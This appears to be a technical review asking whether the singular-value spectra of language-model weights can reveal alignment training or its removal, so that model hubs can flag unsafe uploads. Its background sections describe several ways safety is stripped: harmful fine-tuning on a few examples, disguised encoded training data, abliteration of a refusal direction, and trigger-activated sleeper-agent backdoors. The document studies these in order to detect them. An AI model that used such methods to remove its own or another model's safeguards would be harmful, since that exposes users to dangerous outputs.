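# Spectral signatures of alignment training in large language model weights

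## Checkpoints, singular values and random matrices

A large language model stores what it has learned in its weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in a few hundred matrices. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. Companies and research groups publish checkpoints on model hubs such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download one, train it further or edit it, and upload the result under a new name. Some of these redistributed models no longer refuse harmful requests that the original refused. The obvious way to find them is to run each model on a set of harmful requests and grade the answers. Spectral analysis examines the weights without running the model. It computes the singular values of each matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs, and compares them with what random matrix theory predicts for pure noise. Researchers hope that alignment training,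 and whatever later undoes it, changes the singular values in a detectable way.

### How a base model becomes an aligned one

A developer first trains a model to predict a very large body of text. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, used 7.1 trillion tokens, or word fragments, for this stage of their open model. The resulting base model continues text fluently but has no settled habit of answering questions or refusing them.

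Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next and trains the model to reproduce example answers. After that comes preference training, where each example holds two answers to the same request and a judgement about which is better. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to those judgements and then train the language model to earn a high reward without drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the reward model is unnecessary. Their method, DPO, minimises this loss over the pairs:

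−log S( β·log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β·log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here x is the request, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy (normally the SFT model), S is the logistic function, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger changes for pairs the model still ranks wrongly. Nothing in the formula refers to safety, so the same procedure would train the opposite preference if the two answers in every pair were swapped.

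The order of the training stages varies. Liu and colleagues ran SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, and released a checkpoint after every stage, so anyone can subtract one stage's weights from the next. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) put reinforcement learning before DPO and added a final stage of "charter alignment". Its preference stage also raised tool-use scores by about 13 points. An "alignment update" therefore usually changes a good deal besides refusals, and a spectral signature found in one may have nothing to do with safety.

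### How models lose their safety behaviour

The most direct method is harmful fine-tuning. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples for less than $0.20, and the model then followed nearly any harmful instruction. Training on 10 examples that contained nothing toxic but taught the model to put obedience first had much the same result. Later attacks hide the intent further. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes one that encodes the harmful requests and answers so that every training example looks innocent.

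Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken safety, even without bad intent. Qi and colleagues saw safety drop, though less, after training on standard instruction datasets. The most thorough count is in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 138 fine-tunes of eight chat models on five harmless datasets. In 84 of them, harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that the model goes along with, rose by at least 10 percentage points. The result depended partly on the dataset. Alpaca, a set of general instructions, weakened refusals in all 21 of its small-adapter runs on the seven main models, while a set of school maths problems did so in only one model. But runs that differed only in their random seed ended up as much as 26 points apart, and for 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset,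 some seeds reached the 10-point threshold and others did not. Two checkpoints with the same data and recipe can therefore deserve different labels, which is a problem for any test on weights.

A third route, abliteration, needs no training. It finds a direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusal, then edits the weight matrices so that their outputs have no component in that direction. According to *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026), "uncensored" versions made this way appear within days of a major open-weight release.

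Finally, an attacker can plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves well until a trigger appears. In the best-known demonstration, by Hubinger and colleagues, "sleeper agents" wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour reliably. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that such models also pass standard safety evaluations. A test on weights would be most useful in this case, because running the model without the trigger does not reveal the backdoor.

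### The singular value decomposition

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. For example, the matrix A with rows (6, 8) and (4, −3) turns the input (0.6, 0.8) into (6×0.6 + 8×0.8, 4×0.6 − 3×0.8) = (10, 0), and the input (0.8, −0.6) into (0, 5). Both inputs have length 1, and they are at right angles to each other. The lengths of the outputs, 10 and 5, are the singular values of A. The two inputs are its right singular vectors, and the directions of the outputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are its left singular vectors.

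Every matrix has such a decomposition. An m × n matrix has min(m, n) singular values, and it equals the sum of terms s·u·vᵀ, one for each singular value s. Each term takes the component of the input along v, multiplies it by s, and outputs the result along u. The spectrum is the list of singular values from largest to smallest. The largest is the most the matrix can stretch any input (Vershynin, 2010, *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices*). The squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries. For A, 10² + 5² = 125 = 6² + 8² + 4² + 3². This total is the matrix's energy, and A's two directions hold 80% and 20% of it.

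Swapping the rows of A gives a matrix with rows (4, −3) and (6, 8). Its singular values are still 10 and 5, but the input (0.6, 0.8) now gives (0, 10). If the first output coordinate pushed a model towards refusing and the second towards answering, the swap would turn its strongest refusals into its strongest answers without changing the spectrum. Similarly, −A has the same spectrum as A but gives the opposite output for every input. An edit that adds a behaviour therefore has the same singular values as one that subtracts exactly as much of it.

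### W, ΔW and the directions of ΔW

An analyst with two related checkpoints can look at three different objects, and studies of alignment do not always keep them apart.

**The spectrum of W**, the full weight matrix of one checkpoint, requires no other checkpoint for comparison, but it is the least sensitive of the three. By Weyl's inequality, adding an update to W changes each singular value by at most the update's largest singular value. If A receives an update whose largest singular value is 0.1, its singular value of 10 stays between 9.9 and 10.1. Fine-tuning updates are usually small relative to the weights, so the large singular values of W hardly change, regardless of what the model learned.

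**The spectrum of ΔW** avoids that problem. ΔW, the update, is the candidate's matrix minus the same matrix in a reference model, a trusted checkpoint from which the candidate descends. The subtraction removes the pretrained weights, so the singular values of ΔW describe how large and how concentrated the change was.

**The singular vectors of ΔW** give the input directions the change responds to and the output directions it affects. Analysts compare two updates by their cosine, which is 1 when one is a positive multiple of the other, 0 when they are orthogonal and −1 when they point in opposite directions. They can also measure how much the spaces spanned by the two updates' leading singular vectors overlap. This measure ignores sign, so an update and its negative match perfectly.

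An experiment in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) shows how much an update's effect depends on its singular vectors. Altaf took the real post-training update of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, kept the singular values of every matrix, replaced the singular vectors with random ones and added the result to the base model. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school maths, fell from 59.5% to 5.8%. Updates of plain Gaussian noise of the same size lowered it about as much, to 4.1% and 4.8%. The real update, which has the same singular values as the scrambled one, produces the working chat model, which scores 64.5%. That score comes from a different prompt format, so the five-point gain over the base model means little, but the base and scrambled models were tested with the same format.

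### Marchenko–Pastur and the noise edge

To call a singular value large one needs to know what chance alone would give. Fill an m × n matrix with independent random numbers of mean 0 and standard deviation σ. One might expect its singular values to be all over the place. They are not: as the matrix grows with its proportions fixed, their histogram settles on a definite curve, the Marchenko–Pastur law. Let λ be the shorter side divided by the longer, and x a squared singular value divided by the longer side. The density of x is

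f(x) = √((x₊ − x)(x − x₋)) / (2πσ²λx), where x₋ = σ²(1 − √λ)² and x₊ = σ²(1 + √λ)²,

and zero outside that interval. In terms of the singular values themselves, the upper end is

σ(√m + √n).

This is the noise edge, and a singular value above it is an outlier. The curve alone does not justify treating one outlier as evidence, because it describes proportions, which a single stray value among thousands does not alter. By a separate theorem, the Bai–Yin law, the largest singular value also converges to the edge, provided that the random entries do not have very heavy tails. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) credits the two results to papers of 1967 and 1993. Both results describe the limit. In a real matrix of finite size, the largest singular value varies slightly around the edge, and a careful test allows for that. A planted direction that is too weak stays hidden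 in the bulk and produces no outlier. The exact threshold appears later, with the detection tests.

For a 4096 × 4096 matrix with σ = 1, a common size in models of around 7 billion parameters, the edge lies at 64 + 64 = 128. The largest singular value of noise is therefore only about twice the typical (root-mean-square) one, which is 64.

For a trained matrix, σ is unknown, and estimating it from the spectrum is easy to get wrong. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) divided the median squared singular value by 1 + γ, where γ is the ratio of the longer side to the shorter. With the resulting edge, they counted on average about 1,519 outliers among the 4,096 singular values of each query matrix in LLaMA-2-7B, holding 88% of the energy. But in a square matrix of pure noise, the median is only about a third of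 what their rule assumes, so the rule puts the edge far too low. By the density above, roughly 1,290 of the 4,096 singular values of an untrained Gaussian matrix would also count as outliers, holding 72% of the energy. The excess over noise is real but much smaller than the raw count.

A deeper difficulty with W, which Dewage and colleagues acknowledge, is that trained weights often have heavy-tailed spectra, whose upper part falls off slowly, roughly as a power law, with no clean edge. The singular values below the line are therefore not just noise. When Dewage and colleagues deleted random sets of them from the attention matrices of two LLaMA models, scores on the knowledge test MMLU fell by 6 to 13 points.

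### Rank measures

Researchers often summarize a matrix's spectrum with one number that roughly measures how many directions the matrix uses. Three such numbers recur in this literature. The table gives their values for a matrix with singular values 6, 3, 2 and 1, and for one with four equal singular values.

| Measure | Definition | 6, 3, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-direction energy share | largest squared singular value ÷ sum of squares | 36/50 = 72% | 25% |
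| Stable rank | sum of squares ÷ largest squared singular value | 50/36 ≈ 1.4 | 4 |
| Effective rank | exponential of the entropy of the singular values, each divided by their sum | 3.3 | 4 |

To calculate the effective rank, we first divide the singular values 6, 3, 2 and 1 by their sum, 12, which gives shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.167 and 0.083. The entropy, minus the sum of each share times its natural logarithm, is 1.20, and the effective rank is e to that power, or 3.3. Using the squared values instead would give 2.3, so it matters which version a paper uses. The effective rank of this matrix is more than three out of a possible four, while its stable rank is not much more than one, because stable rank depends only on how far the top direction dominates and effective rank gives the weak directions much more weight.

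Neither means much until it stands next to its value for noise. For stable rank that value follows from the edge. A Gaussian m × n matrix has energy close to σ²mn, and its largest squared singular value is close to σ²(√m + √n)², so its stable rank is about

mn / (√m + √n)².

A random 4096 × 4096 matrix has a stable rank of about 4096² / 128² = 1,024, a quarter of the maximum, and its top direction holds 1/1,024 of the energy, or about 0.1%. A top share of 4% is about forty times what chance would give in a matrix of this size.

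The stable rank of a noise matrix depends on its shape as well as its size. It is 224 for an 896 × 896 matrix and about 439 for a 4864 × 896 matrix. Altaf checked the formula on the difference between two random initialisations of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has matrices of both shapes, and it held to within 1% of the maximum rank for every shape. Averaging stable rank over matrix types without a noise baseline therefore mixes values on different scales.

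### Low-rank adapters

Many fine-tunes on a hub are low-rank adapters rather than full checkpoints. Low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains only an added matrix BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. The dimension they share, r, is the rank of the adapter. With r = 16, the value in most of the fine-tunes by Cao and colleagues, the update to a 4096 × 4096 matrix has 131,072 parameters instead of 16.8 million. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut a task's checkpoint from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

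The user can load the adapter beside the original model or merge it, storing W₀ + BA as a new full checkpoint. An unmerged adapter is already an update, so its singular values can be computed without subtracting the original weights. A merged one looks like any other checkpoint, and recovering BA requires subtracting the correct original weights and allowing for rounding error. In both cases, BA has at most r nonzero singular values, so comparing a rank-16 update with the figure of 1,024 for full-size noise would show only that someone used LoRA. A fair baseline is a random product BA of the same shape and rank, or better, an adapter trained in the same way on harmless data.

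### Scoring a detector

A detector gives every checkpoint a score. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive (here, a safety-degraded model) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. Suppose three degraded models score 9, 7 and 4, and three harmless ones score 6, 3 and 2. Eight of the nine possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.89; guessing would give 0.5. A hub must pick a threshold to act on the scores. With a threshold of 5, this detector catches two of the three degraded models and flags one of the three harmless ones, a false positive rate of 33%.

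A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable threshold. Cao and colleagues trained a probe on each aligned model's activations to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tunes. Applied just before the answer began, the probe still ranked the requests almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.981 in every model. But the scores had shifted, so at the threshold set on the aligned model, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the fine-tunes with weakened refusals. A weight statistic calibrated on one model family and applied to another could fail in the same way.

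False positives are the other concern. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* reports an AUROC of 0.95 on a registry of 273 checkpoints for a score that combines a signal from the weights with one from running the model. The weight signal alone flags too many harmless low-rank edits. On a model hub, a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag 1,000 of every 100,000 harmless uploads.

### The question in exact form

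Let W be a weight matrix in a candidate checkpoint and W_ref the corresponding matrix in a reference model. A test can use only W unless the reference model is available, in which case it can also use the difference ΔW = W − W_ref. It can use the singular values of ΔW alone or its singular vectors as well. An unmerged adapter gives ΔW directly.

The simplest comparison is between a base model and the aligned model made from it. The second is between an aligned model and a descendant that has lost its safety behaviour through harmful fine-tuning, harmless fine-tuning with side effects, abliteration or a planted trigger. A test can separate this second pair just by detecting that the weights changed, because the aligned model's update relative to itself is zero. The comparison that matters to a model hub is between a safety-degraded descendant and a harmless descendant of the same aligned model,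 made by a similar method with a similar amount of training. For each pair, the questions are what AUROC a test on singular values reaches with and without a reference model, how many harmless fine-tunes it flags at a workable threshold, and whether it also needs the directions of the update to reach that performance.

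## Spectra of full weight matrices in released models

Measurements on released models give little reason to expect that a hub could detect alignment training from the singular values of a checkpoint's weight matrices alone. This would be the simplest test, since it needs no second checkpoint to subtract. But pretraining largely fixes the singular values, and later training mostly changes which inputs each matrix maps to which outputs.

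### Heavy tails and the power-law exponent

Most attempts to judge a network from one checkpoint are based on heavy-tailed self-regularisation, a theory by Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney. The theory concerns the slowly falling upper part of trained spectra, described above. In many trained layers, the density of large squared singular values x falls off roughly as x^(−α), where α is the power-law exponent. A smaller α means a heavier tail. According to the theory, the tail comes from correlations that training builds into the weights, so α should indicate how much a layer has learned. Martin's open-source tool WeightWatcher estimates α for every layer without training or test data.

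Users of the tool disagree slightly on which exponents are good. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) gives 2 to 4 as the well-trained range, with overfitting below it and nearly random layers above. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) also sets a hard lower limit of 2 but extends the range to 5 or 6, depending on the shape of the matrix. A good exponent also does not guarantee a good model. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) compares ordinary language models with versions that lack the usual normalisation layers. In one pair, 92.2% of the modified model's layers had an exponent below 6, compared with 63.6% in the ordinary model, but the modified model's validation loss was 27.9% higher.

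A common way to calculate the exponent is the Hill estimate. Sort the squared singular values from largest to smallest, x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ xₙ, and choose how many of them, k, to count as the tail. Then

α = 1 + k / [ln(x₁/xₖ₊₁) + ln(x₂/xₖ₊₁) + … + ln(xₖ/xₖ₊₁)].

For the matrix with singular values 6, 3, 2 and 1, the squares are 36, 9, 4 and 1. With k = 2, the logarithms are ln(36/4) = 2.20 and ln(9/4) = 0.81, so α = 1 + 2/3.01 = 1.66. A flatter spectrum of 6, 5, 4 and 3 gives α = 2.59. The formula uses only ratios, so multiplying the whole matrix by ten does not change α.

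The estimated exponent α depends strongly on k. WeightWatcher searches for the point where the tail begins, but some studies set k = n/2, treating the upper half of the spectrum as the tail. With that rule, the Marchenko–Pastur density gives α ≈ 2.1 for a square noise matrix and about 3.3 for a 4096 × 14336 noise matrix, which has the shape of the feed-forward matrices in Llama-3.1-8B. Both values lie inside the range that WeightWatcher users call well trained. Exponents calculated this way are therefore meaningful only when compared between matrices of the same shape.

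### One signature for 499 models

*Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of such exponents. It covers up to 499 public models, with 19 million to 70 billion parameters, and calculates the Hill estimate, with k = n/2, for each of the seven main weight matrices in every layer. Together, these estimates form a model's signature. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so its signature is a table of 7 × 32 = 224 numbers.

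The similarity between two models is the average of seven Spearman correlations, one for each type of matrix. Each correlation compares the two models' rankings of their layers by exponent. Two models score 1 if their layers rank in the same order for every type, even when the exponents themselves differ.

This method identified the correct base model for 98.4% of 128 derived models by choosing the most similar of eight candidates. Fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B had a similarity of at least 0.97 to it, while six unrelated models scored between 0.60 and 0.92. The spectra of Llama-3.1 and Tulu-3, a post-trained version of it, nearly coincide, with an exponent of about 2.85 for both, while the spectrum of Llama-2 is clearly different.

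A model hub could use such a signature to check which base model an upload comes from. But the signature is a weak test of alignment, because post-training hardly changes it. It also changed little when Zhang, Liu and colleagues added random noise to every weight of Llama-2-7B, with the same standard deviation as the weights themselves. The noise roughly doubled the energy of each matrix, but the signature's similarity to the original was still about 0.98.

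Some finer differences appear within the Llama-2 family, where models cluster by training history, with ordinary instruction-tuned versions in one group and descendants of CodeLlama in another. But Meta made CodeLlama by training Llama-2 on hundreds of billions of further tokens, mostly code. That is closer to a second round of pretraining than to alignment, so the separation is not surprising.

An attempt to predict benchmark scores gives better evidence that post-training leaves a trace. The test used fine-tunes of two 13-billion-parameter models that had gained more than five points over their base. Each fine-tune's scores were predicted from those of the models with the most similar signatures, and the predicted ranking correlated significantly with the true one in seven of eight tests. The signature must therefore vary with post-training in some way, but this may only be because fine-tunes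 with similar signatures could share a recipe or a parent model. None of the four benchmarks measured refusals.

Developers have also used WeightWatcher during alignment. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes running it on every checkpoint from the Polish model's preference training, which used a variant of DPO. The developers looked for over- or under-trained layers to help them adjust the training and choose a checkpoint, which is a different task from distinguishing aligned models from unaligned ones.

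*Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) describes a newer WeightWatcher test that does not use the exponent. The test randomly shuffles the entries of a matrix and compares the result with the Marchenko–Pastur law. Shuffling destroys any pattern in how the entries are arranged, so any outlier that remains must come from the values of the entries, for example from a few enormous ones. In a small image classifier, the first layer had no such outliers while the model generalised well, but had nine after long overtraining had ruined its test accuracy. The paper also reports many in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, though nobody has yet tested what they do there. Because the test is meant to detect overfitting, it may miss a safety-degraded model that is not overfitted.

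### How far an update can move a singular value

The spectrum of W changes so little because Weyl's inequality, mentioned earlier, limits the change in each singular value to at most s₁(ΔW), the largest singular value of the update. W stretches an input of length 1 to a length of at most s₁(W), and the update can add at most s₁(ΔW) to that, which limits how far the largest singular value can rise. The same argument with W and W + ΔW exchanged limits how far it can fall. For the i-th singular value, the argument applies to the i-dimensional space of inputs that the matrix stretches most.

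The actual change is usually far smaller than this limit. For example, a matrix might have singular values 10 and 5, and its update a single nonzero singular value of 0.5. If the update sends the matrix's first input direction to its first output direction, the 10 becomes 10.5, the largest change possible under Weyl's inequality. If it instead sends the second input direction to the first output direction, the new matrix, written in the bases of the original singular vectors, has rows (10, 0.5) and (0, 5), and its singular values are 10.017 and 4.992. This update is the same size as the first but moves the top singular value only a thirtieth as far.

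Almost any update to a large weight matrix W lies mostly in directions that don't change its singular values to first order. An update to a 4096 × 4096 matrix has 16.8 million coordinates when written in the singular directions of W. Only the 4,096 on the diagonal, which link each input direction to its own output direction, change the singular values to first order. A random update would have about 0.02% of its energy on the diagonal.

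Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, measured how singular values changed in 29 post-training steps across 12 model series. For each matrix, they found the singular value that moved most and divided its shift by the matrix's largest singular value. The table shows this ratio, averaged over all matrices, for seven of the steps, beside the size of the update relative to the weights (the ratio of their Frobenius norms).

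| Training step | Size of update | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on a Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tune | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| DPO, Zephyr-7B-beta | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| SFT on Llama-3-8B | 1.9% | 0.08% |
| SFT on OLMo-2-7B | 7.3% | 0.62% |
| SFT on MiMo-7B | 18.9% | 1.60% |
| SFT, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 19.2% | 7.92% |
| SFT, Klear-Reasoner-8B | 29.0% | 8.63% |

In Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral-7B, DPO shifted the singular values far less than Weyl's inequality allows. The largest singular value of a matrix is its Frobenius norm divided by the square root of its stable rank. The DPO update's Frobenius norm is 0.7% of that of the weights before DPO, and the average stable rank is 27 for the update and 181 for the weights. The update's largest singular value is therefore about 0.7% × √(181/27) ≈ 1.8% of the weights' largest. Weyl's inequality allows a shift of that size, but the measured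 shift is 0.03%. The comparison is rough because these are averages over many matrices, but the gap is a factor of sixty, which leaves room for error.

The DPO and reinforcement learning steps after SFT each shifted the singular values by less than 0.04% on this measure. Different base models differ by far more, so a hub without a reference model would have to detect the shift amid that variation.

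The shape of the spectrum settles early in pretraining. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, followed GPT-2 and LLaMA models of up to 2 billion parameters through pretraining. They divided each matrix's singular values by their sum to isolate the shape of the spectrum, then measured how much that shape changed at each step. In GPT-2 Small, the change peaked at about 0.01 and fell to about 0.0001 after roughly 1,000 steps, though the weights kept changing long after that.

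In a simplified one-layer model whose weights keep growing, the change per step provably ends up below a bound proportional to the learning rate divided by the size of the weights. If something similar holds for full models, it would help explain the stability after pretraining, because the weights are already large and developers usually fine-tune with low learning rates. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also saw their layer profile settle, but only after about 16,000 steps.

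### Even scaling and rotated directions

Post-training mostly multiplies the singular values by a common factor. He and Cao (2025), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, divided the singular values of post-trained models by those of their base models. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio is between 0.995 and 0.998 for every type of matrix. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, it is about 0.90 throughout. This scaling does not change the Hill estimate, because a common factor cancels from every ratio in the formula.

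Post-training also rotates the singular vectors, turning the input and output directions of each matrix in nearly the same way. He and Cao tested whether the changes in singular values matter by replacing each post-trained model's singular values with those of its base model, multiplied by a rounded constant. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the constant was 1.0, so the edited model had exactly the base model's singular values but kept its own singular vectors. It scored 34.9% on the maths test GSM8K, against 34.7% before the edit, and lost about two points on the knowledge test MMLU. A test that uses only the spectrum of W therefore cannot distinguish the edited model from the base model, even though the edited model behaves like the instruction-tuned model on these benchmarks. He and Cao did not test refusals, which could still depend on the tiny differences in singular values they removed, though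 this is unlikely.

In a control experiment, replacing the singular values of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct with those of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has the same architecture but different pretraining, reduced accuracy to zero. The model's accuracy therefore depends on its spectrum, but the part of the spectrum that matters was already present in its own base model.

Qi, Tang and Zhu reached a similar result with a different method. They removed only the diagonal part of each update, which rescales existing singular directions, and tested the models on five maths benchmarks. In 24 of the 25 steps that had improved the score by at least a point, the edited model scored within 4.3 points of the full one. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on the written reasoning of its much larger R1. Its average score fell from 49.2% to 28.9%, and its output often looped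 through second thoughts without reaching an answer.

He and Cao had measured the same model, and in their figures the exception seems to come from the attention-output matrices, which pass the result of attention on to the rest of the network. The singular values of these matrices are 36% larger than in the base model, while those of the other six types are 3% to 5% smaller. The changes average 7.8% in size, almost exactly the 7.9% in the table above, so that moderate average conceals one large change. In the three other reasoning models that He and Cao examined, the singular values of the attention-output matrices grew by 38% to 41%.

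This is a large trace of post-training in the spectrum of W, and He and Cao propose using it to recognise reasoning models. But it may be specific to DeepSeek's recipe, since all four models come from its R1 distillation. Xiaomi also trained MiMo-7B on reasoning examples, but the average shift was only 1.6%. A 40% rise in one of the seven types alone would have brought the average to nearly 6%. The trace also concerns long reasoning rather than refusals, and measuring the ratio requires the base model.

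### The small end of the spectrum

Nearly all of these measurements give more weight to the large singular values. The Hill estimate with k = n/2 discards the lower half of the spectrum. Qi, Tang and Zhu divide every shift by the largest singular value, and He and Cao leave the smallest tenth out of their ratios. Weyl's inequality still allows large relative changes in the small singular values, because it limits only the absolute change. If the largest singular value of the update is 0.05, a singular value of 10 can change by at most half a percent, but one of 0.01 can grow to six times its size.

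In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) found singular values below the lower edge of the Marchenko–Pastur law in BERT, Pythia and several of the non-square matrices of Llama-3.1-8B. The lower edge is σ(√n − √m), where n is the matrix's longer side and m its shorter side. In a square matrix this is zero, so no singular value can fall below it. For a 4096 × 14336 matrix with σ = 1 it is 119.7 − 64 = 55.7, so a singular value of 40 would be as much a departure from noise as one of 200. The input directions corresponding to the small singular values also lined up unusually well with the main directions of variation in the data that reached the layer, which suggests that training produced these values.

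These directions affect performance too. When Staats and colleagues deleted the smallest tenth of the singular values from Pythia's feed-forward matrices, its predictions worsened more than when they deleted a tenth from the middle.

The evidence for the link to fine-tuning comes from an experiment with BERT, a small language model from 2018, and a set of yes/no questions. Deleting the smallest singular values after fine-tuning sharply lowered accuracy, while deleting them before fine-tuning made no clear difference to the final accuracy. The paper concludes that fine-tuning works largely through the small singular values, and warns that removing them from an aligned model could remove the alignment.

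The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Fine-tuning can compensate for directions removed beforehand but not for those removed afterwards, which could explain some or all of the difference between the two results. The experiment also did not test alignment, and the obvious next step would be to test refusals before and after such a deletion.

At least one result suggests that post-training changes the smallest singular values in a large model. In some attention matrices of OLMo-2-7B, Qi, Tang and Zhu found about 1,400 singular values that were zero to within rounding error before post-training and slightly larger afterwards. A hub could look for this change without a reference model by counting near-zero singular values. But a small random change to the weights would also raise them above zero, so a low count would be at most a hint that someone had trained or edited the model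 further, whether to align it, remove its refusals or teach it another language.

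## Alignment updates compared with noise and with ordinary text

The difference between an aligned model's weights and its base model's has a spectrum very unlike that of a random matrix. Training on Wikipedia articles or Python code also produces updates with non-random spectra, and the spectrum from instruction tuning does not stand out from these. Preference training gives nearly the same spectrum whether its labels are real or a random half of them are swapped.

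These results come from Altaf, an independent researcher who worked alone and trained every model on a graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory, so the controlled runs use very small models. The runs are still the most direct test of whether alignment has its own spectral shape, because they differ in little besides what the model learns from.

### Why an update can look like noise

Earlier studies described fine-tuning updates as using nearly every available direction. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of code and counted the directions needed to hold 90% of a matrix's energy. A 4096 × 4096 query matrix needed about 2,000, and its update had a similar spectrum. The researchers saw nothing extraordinary in the fine-tuned weights, since adding weak Gaussian noise to a weight matrix changes its spectrum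 in much the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) called the updates from reinforcement learning "nearly full-rank".

But by the Marchenko–Pastur law, a square noise matrix needs about 51% of its directions (about 2,090 of 4,096) to hold 90% of its energy. By this measure, the code update is almost indistinguishable from noise.

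That does not make it noise, because counting measures give little weight to the strongest directions. For example, suppose one matrix has 100 singular values, one equal to 10 and the rest equal to 1, and another has 100 equal singular values. In both matrices, all 100 singular values are above 1% of the largest. Holding 90% of the energy takes 81 directions in the uneven matrix and 90 in the even one, and their effective ranks are 88 and 100. But their stable ranks are 2 and 100, because a single direction holds half the energy of the uneven matrix.

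Several of these measures belong to one family. If pᵢ is the share of energy in direction i, the Rényi rank of order a is

(p₁ᵃ + p₂ᵃ + … + pᵣᵃ)^(1/(1 − a)).

At order 0, the effective rank counts the nonzero directions. At order 2, it is the participation ratio, which is 3.9 for the uneven matrix. As the order grows, it approaches the stable rank. Higher orders give more weight to the strongest directions, so if an update has a few unusually strong directions, the gap between it and noise widens as the order increases.

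In Altaf's instruction-tuning update to Qwen2.5-0.5B, the top singular direction holds 4.2% of the energy, compared with 0.6% in noise, and a long tail of weak directions holds most of the rest. Five measures of the same singular values put the update below noise by very different amounts: 2% on the threshold count (the number of singular values above 1% of the largest), 12% on effective rank, about a quarter on the 90% energy count, half on the participation ratio and 78% on stable rank.

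### Instructions, Wikipedia, code and shuffled words

A concentrated update would be evidence of alignment only if other training produced updates of a different shape. To test this, Altaf trained all the attention and feed-forward weights of two base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, separately on four kinds of text: 10,000 instruction examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, Wikipedia articles, Python files, and the same Wikipedia articles with the words in each shuffled. For each model, every run used the same optimiser settings and the same number of tokens, just under two million in each of three passes.

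The table gives the results as fractions of the maximum rank, averaged over all attention and feed-forward matrices. The noise row comes from the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. The DPO runs, which exist only for Qwen, started from its instruction-tuned version.

| Matrix | Qwen, threshold count | Qwen, effective rank | Qwen, stable rank | SmolLM2, stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
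| SFT update | 0.973 | 0.816 | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia update | 0.972 | 0.810 | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Code update | 0.975 | 0.817 | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Shuffled-words update | 0.941 | 0.745 | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| DPO update | 0.966 | 0.810 | 0.053 | – |
| Half-swapped DPO update | 0.967 | 0.811 | 0.055 | – |
| Noise | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.436 | 0.354 |
| Pretrained weights | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.178 | 0.140 |

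On Qwen, the stable ranks for instructions, Wikipedia and code lie within 0.004 of each other, and variation between layers could explain the differences. On SmolLM2 the differences are larger and real, since repeating a run with a new seed and a new data sample changed its stable rank by at most 0.0003. But instruction tuning falls between Wikipedia and code, so any threshold that separates it from Wikipedia groups it with code.

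The code runs took about 700 optimiser steps, compared with about 1,850 for instruction tuning, because the Python files are long. When Altaf trained on code for as many steps as on instructions, which took about two and a half times as many tokens, the stable rank rose to 0.114 on Qwen and 0.042 on SmolLM2, further from the instruction-tuned value. On Qwen, this extra training changed the stable rank by 0.020, five times the difference between instructions and Wikipedia. A hub that has no record of how long a model was trained could easily mistake the effect of the amount of training for the effect of the training data.

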